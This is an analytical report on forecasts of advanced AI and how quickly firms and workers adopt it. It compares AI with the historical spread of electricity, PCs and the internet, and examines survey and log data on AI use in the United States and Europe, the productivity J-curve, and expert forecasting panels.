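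Vague wording makes a forecast easier to defend. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, says vague claims are more likely to come true, but detailed ones are still worth making because they give people specific hypotheses to consider. Brundage, a researcher who scored his own forecasts for 2017, had trouble judging one about "impressive" progress and asked outside specialists to help. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely before putting the chance at about 6%.

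Graders can also disagree about a forecast that gives an exact number. The *AI 2027* team, grading its own forecast, calls progress on SWE-bench Verified "surprisingly slow", while *Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside reader, calls the same forecast "remarkably close". The outside reader counts a score of 82% from late September, a month after the forecast's deadline, and lists an August model at 80%, where the team lists it at 74.5%.

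More often, the people grading a forecast are sympathetic to the forecaster. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, says he got it all right and then lists exceptions. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and the expected wave of AI propaganda didn't appear. The forecast was impressive, but an independent grader might have put the exceptions first.

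Even fairly graded short-term forecasts may not show who is right about 2040. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy so far had no clear relationship to their views on long-term risks. The superforecasters' median forecast for the arrival of a broadly capable AI, able to pass a two-hour Turing test (imitating a person in conversation) and three other tests, was 2060 (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*), while the experts' was 2046. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later.

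## How long earlier technologies took to spread, and whether AI will be quicker

Even if we knew when advanced AI will exist, we would not know how long firms will take to use it. Some of the best evidence about that lag comes from earlier general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Writers who expect AI to take decades to spread often cite electricity. Those who expect it to spread quickly can point to the internet, or to the spread of generative AI so far.

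### Electric motors in factories

American factories probably began to drive machines with electricity in 1883, but in 1899 electric motors still made up less than 5% of their capacity for driving machinery. David, an economist at Stanford University, made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He wanted to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity, and pointed out that 1900 came about as long after Edison's light bulb as 1990 did after the first microprocessor. Only 3% of homes had electric lighting by 1900, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article on David's work.

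*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains how factories worked before electricity. In most, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

At first, factory owners changed only the source of power. They replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left every shaft and belt in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the work inside changed little.

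In the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft with its own motor. They could then switch off any group that nobody was using. Devine reports that this typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal, but fuel was only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product. Even the largest of these savings cut total costs by less than 1%, so saving fuel gave owners little reason to rebuild a factory.

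The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Unit drive usually cost more to install because each motor had to meet its machine's peak load, while a motor that drove a group only had to meet the group's average. Separate motors often needed five to seven times the capacity in total. But without shafts, managers could arrange the machines in the order the work passed between them. Cranes could travel overhead, and buildings could be lighter because the roof no longer held up tons of metal. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so the typical gain may have been smaller, but even a tenth of the reported gain would have been worth more than the coal.

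Most factories took decades to switch to electric motors. The motors made up 25% of factories' power capacity in 1909. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts their share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. In the thirty or so years before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap was over 5% a year, and it widened in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

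David and Wright think the main reason for the delay was that old factories still worked. A building designed around shafts might have decades of use left, and it did not pay to replace it early. Electricity from power stations also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914, so the difficulty of redesigning factories explains only part of the delay. They attribute part of the 1920s boom to a change that had little to do with electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly wages rose 50% to 70% relative to prices in about a decade, which presumably gave employers a stronger reason to get more from each worker.

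The electric share roughly follows a logistic curve with a speed r of 0.14, so it takes about 31 years to rise from 10% to 90%. If advanced AI existed today, already had a 5% share and spread at this pace, it would reach half of its eventual users in the late 2040s. Factories probably changed more slowly than the curve, because a motor that merely turned an old shaft counted as electric. One shoe factory in Maine still worked that way in 1962.

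Some of the causes of this delay hardly apply to AI. A firm can use AI over its existing internet connection, without replacing its building. The need to reorganise work applies more. An insurer that gives its clerks a chatbot but keeps every form and approval step has done much the same as the mill in Taftville.

David's comparison with computers has held up fairly well. American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the microprocessor, although it fell back a decade later. David defended the comparison in a later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, which offers further evidence against sceptics who thought electrification and computerisation had little in common.

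### Adoption lags across countries

Electric motors are only one case, and one that someone arguing that technology spreads slowly would be likely to choose. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies spread faster. An earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) gives an average of 47 years and separate figures for each technology.

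| Technology | Invented | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 years |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 years |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 34 years |
| PCs | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 years |

On average, the adoption lag shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so computers and globalisation did not start it. It can't continue forever, as Comin and Hobijn acknowledge. If the lag kept falling at that rate from the internet's eight years, it would reach zero for technologies invented in about 2002 and be negative for later ones such as ChatGPT, which is impossible.

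The lags for recent technologies are also probably too short. The data end in 2003, so the longest possible lag for the internet was 20 years, and countries that had not yet adopted it were left out of the average. Only 60 countries had usable internet figures. The 2003 cutoff matters much less for railways and electricity, which had existed for over a century by then, so at least part of the acceleration is real.

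A more important limitation for forecasting general use is that these lags don't measure how long a technology takes to reach any particular share of users. Comin and Hobijn infer each country's adoption date from the shape of its usage curve, which is steep soon after a technology arrives and flatter later. Their method dates the adoption of steamships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina and 1959 in Nigeria. It dates Singapore's adoption of the internet to 1990, when hardly anyone there could have used it. An eight-year lag is therefore the time a technology takes to arrive in a country, and most people may start using it much later.

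Later studies separate when a technology arrives from how much it is used. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which covers 25 technologies in 139 countries, estimates when each technology reaches a country and how intensively the country then uses it. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the method to 31 technologies. It finds that they arrive after an average lag of 41 years, and that developing economies use them about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. Generative AI reached most of the world within months, so it may be the fastest technology yet to arrive, but that is little evidence of how much work people will use it for.

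### The dispute over starting dates

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare electricity, the PC, the internet and generative AI on a timeline that starts at each technology's first usable product. They divide a technology's early history into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For PCs, these are the microprocessor in 1971, the Apple II and its rivals in 1977, and the IBM PC in 1981. For AI, they are AlexNet in 2012, GPT-2 in February 2019 and ChatGPT in November 2022. They count the power line from Niagara Falls in 1896 as the first usable product for electricity, and the commercial internet in 1995 as the equivalent for the internet.

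Measured this way, AI has spread faster at work than computers did and about as fast as the internet. In the second quarter of 2026, seven years after GPT-2, 45% of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs. Computers took sixteen years to reach a similar level, 46% of workers in 1993. The internet took about seven years to reach 42%, in 2001.

Bick, Blandin and Deming, whose survey supplied the AI figures, think AI has spread faster than both the PC and the internet. *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, a 2024 Harvard Gazette interview with Deming, explains the comparison. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the PC had reached 20% after three, the earliest point with data. The PC figure is from 1984, so they are counting from the IBM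 PC's release in 1981, while Esposito and Zhang count from 1977.

Esposito and Zhang's own figures show how much the starting date matters. The table gives the time each technology took to reach 42% to 46% of American workers. Esposito and Zhang give no breakthrough date for the internet, so the table uses 1969, when its predecessor ARPANET first linked computers. They also give no separate date for its mass standard, so the table uses 1995 twice.

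| Clock starts at | PC | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 22 years | 32 years | 13½ years |
| First usable product | 16 years | 6 years | 7 years |
| Mass standard | 12 years | 6 years | 3½ years |

AI spread faster than the PC whichever starting date is used. It spread more slowly than the internet only if we count from GPT-2, which is a doubtful equivalent of the commercial internet. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages as a research model, and few people who weren't programmers could use it. By contrast, anyone with enough money could buy an Apple II in 1977, and companies were selling internet access to the public in 1995. The nearest equivalent for AI may be GPT-3, which OpenAI began offering to selected customers in June 2020. Counting from then, AI took about six years, the same as the internet.

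The internet's figure is uncertain too. The share of workers using it reportedly rose from 26% in 2000 to 42% in 2001 and was still 42% in 2003. A rise of 16 points in about a year, followed by none in the next two, looks more like the result of a change in the survey than a real jump in use. If the true rise was more gradual, the internet may have passed 40% a year or two later than the surveys suggest, or much earlier.

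Esposito and Zhang say that 33% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in mid-2024, while the Harvard Gazette reports 28% for August, perhaps because the survey team later revised its results. Both figures are well above the 16% of workers who used the internet in 1997, two to three years after it opened commercially.

ChatGPT's release is probably the best starting point for estimating how quickly advanced AI would spread, because the adoption lag begins with the first system that can do the work. The model behind ChatGPT could do a fair amount of what people now ask of a chatbot, most of which was beyond GPT-2. About three and a half years after the release, a little under half of American workers had started using the technology. If advanced AI appeared in the early 2030s and people took it up as quickly, a similar share would be using it for something well before 2040.

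AI has spread faster than earlier technologies partly because it builds on them. Deming points out that people already had computers and internet access when ChatGPT arrived, so they could try it at once. The basic IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, and ChatGPT was free. AI's lead is even larger in homes, where no employer pays. Esposito and Zhang find that 39% to 45% of adults used generative AI five to six years after GPT-2. PC ownership took 22 years from 1977 to reach that share of households, and electric service took 26 years from 1896. Advanced AI would have the same advantage, so the speed is real, but trying AI once shows much less commitment than buying a computer.

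Firms have been slower to adopt AI than their employees. By October 2026, 24% of American employers used AI in some part of their business, according to Esposito and Zhang. A similar share of workers used a computer in 1984.

A fairer comparison with electricity would look at how much of the work each technology does. For electricity, this is the share of factory power that came from electric motors. The closest equivalent for AI is the share of work hours that AI assists, which was about 6% in mid-2026. Electric motors passed 5% of factory power around 1899 or 1900, about 16 years after factories first used them but only three or four years after Niagara. So AI has reached a similar share either much faster than electricity or at about the same pace, depending on which starting point is used for electricity. The two measures are only loosely alike, because a chatbot used during an hour of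 work doesn't replace that whole hour.

### The case for decades

The best-known argument that AI will take decades to change the economy is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI will spread through the same stages as those technologies, and that each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go.

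Their argument starts with invention, in which researchers develop better methods and models, such as a language model that can read a medical scan. This stage can move very fast, and nearly all benchmarks measure it. Developers then have to turn the model into a product, which takes longer because a product has to be reliable. A model that reads 97% of scans correctly is of limited use to a hospital that can't tell which 3% it has misread. Developers often learn about such failures only from real use, so they have to release a product carefully, watch what goes wrong and improve it. Self-driving cars went through this process for over a decade.

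After that, people and firms start using the product. Finally, organisations change their jobs, procedures and rules to get the full benefit from it, as factories did when they rebuilt around separate motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this stage to be the slowest, because it depends on how fast people and institutions can change, which has little to do with how fast models improve.

Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of software that Epic, a health records company, sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in an outside evaluation it missed about two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. After such failures, hospitals have good reason to test the next product for longer. Regulation adds delay when a regulator must approve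 a system or the law requires a person to take responsibility for its decisions.

They are not persuaded by the fast spread of chatbots. They object that Bick, Blandin and Deming's comparison with the PC ignores how many hours people use AI and how much more a PC cost. They are right on both points, and the share of hours spent using AI is low, though it has been rising. Their objections show that AI's spread has been shallow, but don't settle how quickly it will deepen.

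In November 2026, economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that firms, not the technology, set the pace of AI adoption, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

### The productivity J-curve

If adopting AI requires a lot of reorganisation, productivity may appear to fall before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the letter. It arises because firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also invest in training, new procedures and their own software and data. Official statistics record the cost of this work, but they miss much of what it creates. The difference is easiest to see in two versions of output per worker:

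measured productivity = Y / L

full productivity = (Y + I) / L

Here Y is recorded output, L is the number of workers, and I is the value of the unrecorded investment. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. To prepare for AI, ten of them spend a year redesigning its procedures. The firm produces $9 million of goods that year instead of $10 million, so measured productivity falls by 10% to $90,000 per worker. If the new procedures are worth the $1 million the firm gave up to create them, full productivity is still $100,000 per worker.

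Suppose the redesign then lets each worker produce $120,000. Measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, although workers produce only a fifth more than they did originally. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth while firms are investing and overstate it when the investment pays off. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that by the end of 2017, American productivity was about 16% higher than official figures showed, after counting hidden investment connected with computers and software.

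Because of the J-curve, weak productivity growth in the late 2020s would be poor evidence that AI has failed. It would also be poor evidence of a coming boom, because a useless technology on which firms wasted a lot of effort would produce the same early dip. In American factories, faster productivity growth took about thirty years to arrive, but the theory can't be used to predict whether it would take three years or forty with AI.

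### AI that does its own integration

Advanced AI, unlike the electric motor, might be able to redesign the workplace around itself, since much of the work that slows adoption is done at a computer. That work includes connecting the new system to old databases, writing down procedures that exist only in employees' heads, testing the results and training the staff. The possibility that AI could do much of this itself, which Sarma and colleagues also raise, is the most direct challenge to any forecast based on how long electricity took to spread.

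Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, developed a version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI companies to build a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that would join a firm much as a new employee does, getting an email account, reading the company's documents and asking colleagues questions. The firm would not need to redesign anything, because it already knows how to use remote workers. Aschenbrenner also thinks weaker models may take so much effort to install that many firms will still be struggling with them when the drop-in worker arrives. Adoption could then look slow for years before suddenly speeding up.

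How much time this would save depends on which parts of the work AI can speed up. If W is the number of years of integration work that can be done at a computer, s is how many times faster AI does it, and A is the number of years of everything else, such as approvals, trials and negotiations with staff, the total is:

T = W / s + A

Suppose a bank needs six years of computer work and four years of everything else, one after the other. If AI does the computer work ten times as fast, the total falls from ten years to 4.6, and if AI does it a thousand times as fast, the total is still just over four. For a small design studio with no regulator and little to negotiate, everything else might take a few months, and the whole process could take less than a year. On this view, the lag would differ far more between industries than it did for electricity.

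Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that most of the delay is in A. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI system reduces deaths over a year has to wait a year. A manager who distrusts the system won't give it access to the accounts, even if it could easily connect itself to them. The drop-in worker also needs permission to act, and somebody has to answer for its mistakes. But some of A may shrink too. A company may negotiate faster when a competitor has just cut its prices by a third, and regulators can use AI to read applications.

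AI could also spread through new firms, without waiting for slow organisations to change. A company that starts out with AI has no old procedures to replace, just as a new factory in the 1920s had no old shafts to replace. Esposito and Zhang find some evidence of this route in the computing era. From 1982 to 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost jobs on balance. By 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later employed 42% of workers on company payrolls. Most of them were probably ordinary businesses, such as restaurants, that would have opened without computers, and Esposito and Zhang caution that such totals don't measure the effect of a technology. New firms also took twenty years to reach that share, so replacing old firms is not obviously faster than reforming them.

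The process may have sped up a little. Esposito and Zhang cite recent studies which find that generative AI has raised firm creation by 10% to 20% in the industries where it helps founders most. A rise of that size would still leave most people working for older firms in 2040, unless the new firms grew unusually fast or needed very few people.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

The evidence so far can't settle the argument, because both sides expect today's AI to need a lot of human help. Esposito and Zhang studied American payrolls up to early 2026 and found no clear difference between industries more and less exposed to language models. In their model, a sudden 50% gain in AI's efficiency would have cut hours of paid work by about 4.6% almost at once, which did not happen. The same gain spread over seven years would have cut them by at most 0.23%, too little to detect. They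 acknowledge that the payroll figures would look the same if AI had had no effect. The results are therefore evidence against a sudden shock of the size they assumed, but they can't show how quickly a more capable system would spread.

A better test would measure the adoption lag for each new generation of models. Researchers could choose one occupation and one level of use, such as AI assisting with a quarter of working hours, and record how long firms take to reach it after the release of a model that can do the work. If people and institutions determine the pace of adoption, the lag should stay roughly constant as models improve. If AI can integrate itself into firms' work, the lag should shrink, and firms should need fewer hours from consultants and technical staff for each system they install.

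Comparing industries would also help show what slows AI's spread. Suppose AI became equally good at checking contracts, which an unlicensed clerk may do, and at signing off building plans, which usually needs a licensed professional. If it spread quickly for contracts but slowly for building plans, law and liability would be the main obstacle. If it spread slowly for both, the difficulty of reorganising work would be the more likely cause, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

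The first evidence of how quickly businesses adopt AI will probably come from software companies, because few regulators supervise them and their staff can install AI themselves. For the same reasons, fast adoption there would be weak evidence that a bank or a hospital could move as quickly. Slow adoption would be stronger evidence that other industries will be slow too, because most of them face more obstacles.

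## How widely and how deeply AI is used now

Any estimate of how quickly advanced AI would spread has to start from how people use AI now, but even that is hard to measure. In late 2025, three reputable surveys put AI use in the United States at 18%, 41% and 78%.

### Individuals

The share of American adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI, at work or outside it, rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 51.9% in the second quarter of 2025 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. That is about 2.5 points a quarter, with no sign yet of levelling off. The figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions about 5,000 people online in each round. Bick and colleagues added generative AI to the survey in August 2024. They describe the technology and give ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples before asking about its use. The second-quarter figure is still the latest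 in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a tracker last updated on 18 November 2026.

Use of generative AI outside work rose from 45.9% to 54.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*. In the same survey, 45% of employed adults used generative AI at work.

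Other surveys differ on the trend in AI use at work. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that 50% used AI in their jobs, up from 21% in mid-2023, as reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that a third survey, by Hartley and colleagues, shows a recent fall. The two large surveys showing steady growth probably deserve more weight than the one showing a decline, though all three depend on what people remember and choose to report.

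### Firms

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million American businesses with employees. The survey runs every two weeks, and each business receives it once every 12 weeks. Only about a tenth of the sample, or about 117,000 businesses, responded in the winter of 2025–26 (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026).

Until October 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". Esposito and Zhang report that the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead, and the share immediately jumped to 17%. Nearly all of that jump must have come from the new wording, so joining the two series makes adoption look faster than it was. By October 2026 the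 share was 24%.

Just before the change, adoption seemed to have stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and that use had dropped sharply at firms with more than 250 staff. Any stall was short. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, and it has risen further since.

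Firms have also become better at predicting their own use of AI six months ahead, and no longer overestimate it. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared what businesses expected with what they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. In April 2026, Bonney and colleagues reported an expected share of about 22% by the autumn, slightly below the actual share.

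### Why surveys gave 18%, 41% and 78%

Allen presented the three figures together, from the Census survey, the Real-Time Population Survey and the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives.

| Survey, late 2025 | Who answers | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | Businesses, mostly small | Firms that use AI | 18% |
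| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the biggest difference is between counting firms and counting workers. Firms with 250 or more staff make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56.2% of the jobs. Suppose all of them use AI, and so do 18% of the rest:

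share of firms = 0.9% + 0.18 × 99.1% ≈ 19%

share of workers covered = 56.2% + 0.18 × 43.8% ≈ 64%

The same level of adoption is therefore 19% on one measure and 64% on the other. The second figure counts everyone at an adopting firm, whether or not they use AI themselves, so it should be higher than the figure from a survey of individuals.

But large firms are far below 100% in the Census data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census answers by employment and gets 32%. If smaller firms adopt at 18%, large firms would have to average about 43% to produce that average. Firm size then explains a rise from 18% to 32%, which is less than a quarter of the distance to 78%, so most of the gap must have another cause.

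The most likely explanation is that respondents differ on what counts as using AI. An executive may say yes because one team uses a chatbot. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still expect the question to be about more substantial use, since for two years the Bureau asked only about production. About a tenth of Census respondents said they did not know. Executives may know more about their firms, but they may also feel pressure to say that they use AI.

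European data also suggest that the Census figure is too low. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that about five times as many European firms use AI for any business purpose as use it to produce goods or services. When the Census Bureau similarly broadened its question to cover any business purpose, the share of firms reporting AI use less than doubled. The paper argues that the new question probably still misses a good deal of use.

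A comparison with the survey of individuals supports this. According to the Census data, 41% of jobs are at firms whose workers use AI in their tasks. At about the same time, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their job. Both figures can be exactly right only if nearly everyone at those firms uses AI, and even among computer programmers, about a fifth do not. The Census survey leaves out government workers and the self-employed, which may explain some of the discrepancy but probably not all of it.

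So about a fifth of American businesses used AI at the end of 2025, or somewhat more if the Census question misses some use. Probably well over 41% of workers had an employer that used it, and Allen treats the executives' figure of 78% as an upper bound on the share of workers who had access to AI tools at work.

### How much of the work involves AI

Far fewer people use AI every day than use it at all. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their job, 35% had used it in the past week, and 12% had used it every day that week, according to Allen. Three months later, Gallup put daily use at 13%.

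The share of American work hours that AI assists has grown since late 2024 almost entirely because more workers use it. The share of workers who had used it in the past week rose by about half, from 26% in November 2024 to 39% in the second quarter of 2026, and the share of hours grew by about the same proportion. The St. Louis Fed survey team likewise finds that the average time users spend on AI at work has stayed flat. At that rate of use, AI would assist only about a sixth of work hours even if every worker used it. It could assist most work hours only if people used it for much more of their work.

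Executives use AI even less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Employees averaged about 1.8 hours, according to Altiorem's *Firm data on AI*. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese report on the study, adds that 28% of the executives did not use AI at all and another 41% used it for up to an hour. It also says the executives' average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year, so their use has deepened even if the typical worker's has not.

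AI use varies widely between jobs. The St. Louis Fed team showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. About 87% of computer research scientists used AI for something at work, compared with 80% of chief executives, 8% of receptionists and 5% of animal caretakers. The highest rate for any individual task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, so even people who do the same task differ a lot in whether they use AI for it.

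AI's ability to do the work explains only part of this. Researchers estimate that AI should be able to help with much of the work in clerical jobs, yet clerical workers use it little. The researchers suggest that these workers may have fewer technical skills, or may handle private data that they cannot put into a chatbot. They also found that people with more experience of AI use it for more tasks, which suggests that use will deepen as people gain experience. If so, the hours per user should start to rise.

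In the Census data, 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Estimates for small firms depend heavily on how use is defined. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those had fully integrated it into their main operations. Owners who sign up for business training are probably keener than most to adopt AI. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* looked at payments and found that 6.5% of firms that started in 2025 paid for an AI tool in their first month, four times the rate for firms that started in 2023. This measure leaves out free tools and anything bought after the first month.

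### What company logs add

AI companies can see how people use their products without surveying them. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations. The amount of text it produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025, so roughly half of the growth came from existing customers. Junior staff sent many more messages than senior staff. The most common uses were writing, communication and summarising information.

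Fourfold growth among existing customers could coexist with flat hours per user if more employees at each organisation started using the product, or if newer models wrote more in reply to the same request. Companies that buy ChatGPT Enterprise are also larger and spend more on research than most, so their use may be growing faster than everyone else's. Unattended agents did not yet explain the difference, because nearly all of the text came from ordinary ChatGPT use, but they could matter more later. If someone spends ten minutes briefing an agent that then works for three hours, a survey of active use will record only ten minutes.

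Logs are less reliable for showing which jobs use AI. The St. Louis Fed team compared its survey with data from Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot on which tasks people use AI for, and found that the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. This is partly because the software that classifies the chats usually has no information about the user's occupation, so a lawyer who tidies up a contract and a scientist who polishes a report both appear to be editing. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, a task listed in the official descriptions of jobs held by only 2.4% of workers. Several studies have used such data to estimate which occupations AI affects most, and the team thinks those estimates are probably inaccurate.

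Surveys and logs also leave out different kinds of use. Surveys may understate how many people use AI because people may not count AI that runs inside other software, such as automatic writing suggestions or summaries at the top of search results. ChatGPT Enterprise's records leave out personal accounts, rival products and workers who never log in. A firm that appears to use no AI in OpenAI's data may be a heavy user of Claude. Chatterji and colleagues, who all worked for OpenAI as staff or contractors, acknowledge this. Neither kind of data shows whether the AI's answers were useful.

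### Differences between countries

American workers are more likely than Europeans to use generative AI for their jobs. *Mind the Gap* reports a survey of roughly 3,000 workers in each of seven countries in January and February 2026. In the United States, 43% used it for work, compared with 32% across the six European countries, where the rate ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. The American rate was about 31% in November 2024, so Europe is a little over a year behind. If advanced AI spread in the same way, that delay would barely matter for a forecast about 2040.

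Firms differ in the same direction. In 2025, 7% of American firms and 4% of EU firms used AI to produce goods or services. Among European countries, the share ranged from 9% in Sweden to less than 1% in Serbia. In the executives' survey, which counts any use, the share was 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia, according to @IT. A later round, from May to July 2026, added Canada, Mexico and South Africa. American firms still led, and Mexican and South African firms came last, according to the Stanford tracker. In Canada, *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (2026), a study for the central bank, found that personal use was widespread but that few firms used AI in their operations. None of these surveys covers China or India.

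Differences in the workforce, mainly in occupations, industries and firm size, account for just over half of the gap in AI use between America and Europe. Bick and colleagues could account for nearly all of it when they also considered whether employers encourage their staff to use AI. Workers also used AI more when their employer provided the tools, but training made little difference. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect, and managers may encourage AI most where their staff already want to use it. If encouragement does increase use, though, employers could close much of the gap fairly cheaply.

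### Effects on output and jobs

In *Firm Data on AI*, more than 90% of executives said that AI had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said the same of sales per employee. The Census data show AI-related job cuts at only 2% of firms. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 37% of organisations attributed at least some of their operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier.

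Workers do report that AI saves them time. *Mind the Gap* asked users how much time AI had saved them in the past week. Averaged over all workers, including those who do not use AI, the reported savings were 2.3% of working time in the United States and between 1.0% and 1.8% in the European countries. These results need not conflict with the executives' answers, because a firm's sales per employee can easily move by more than 2% for other reasons, and workers may spend some of the saved time on better work or longer breaks.

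Official statistics offer weak evidence of a larger effect. Bick and colleagues found that American industries with ten percentage points more AI use had about 2.9 points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2025, relative to their earlier trend. European figures showed a similar pattern, but no clear pattern for 2015 to 2019, before generative AI was widely used. But the association looks too strong for AI to be the whole cause. If AI use by 43% of workers saves 2.3% of working time, ten points more use should save about half a percent, less than a fifth of the extra growth. AI may help in ways that people do not count as time saved, but it seems more likely that industries doing well for other reasons adopted AI sooner.

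Large gains in one task can also produce smaller gains in finished products. Suppose AI let programmers write code three times as fast, but writing code were a third of the work behind a software release. If nothing else got faster, they could produce only about 29% more releases. The economist Alex Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that experiments usually test narrow tasks and often train people to use the tools, while workers left to themselves may pick the wrong model or use AI for something unproductive.

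The executives in *Firm Data on AI* expect AI to have a greater effect over the next three years, on average raising productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%. American employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. 60% of the firms expect no effect on productivity, so the average reflects larger gains predicted by a minority. In the 2026 round, only a net 4% of firms expected to start using AI within three years. If they are right, most of the gains will have to come from firms that already use AI using it for more of their work.

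## What experts and forecasters expect by 2040

Several research groups have asked experts and experienced forecasters when they expect AGI. Some respondents think it already exists, and others expect it only in the second half of the century. Part of that disagreement is about AI itself, but a surprising amount comes from differences in how the surveys define AGI and ask for a date.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

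The most detailed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. The institute regularly surveys the same people. At the launch they included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part. Respondents give numerical forecasts and explain them, and the institute scores the forecasts once it knows the outcomes.

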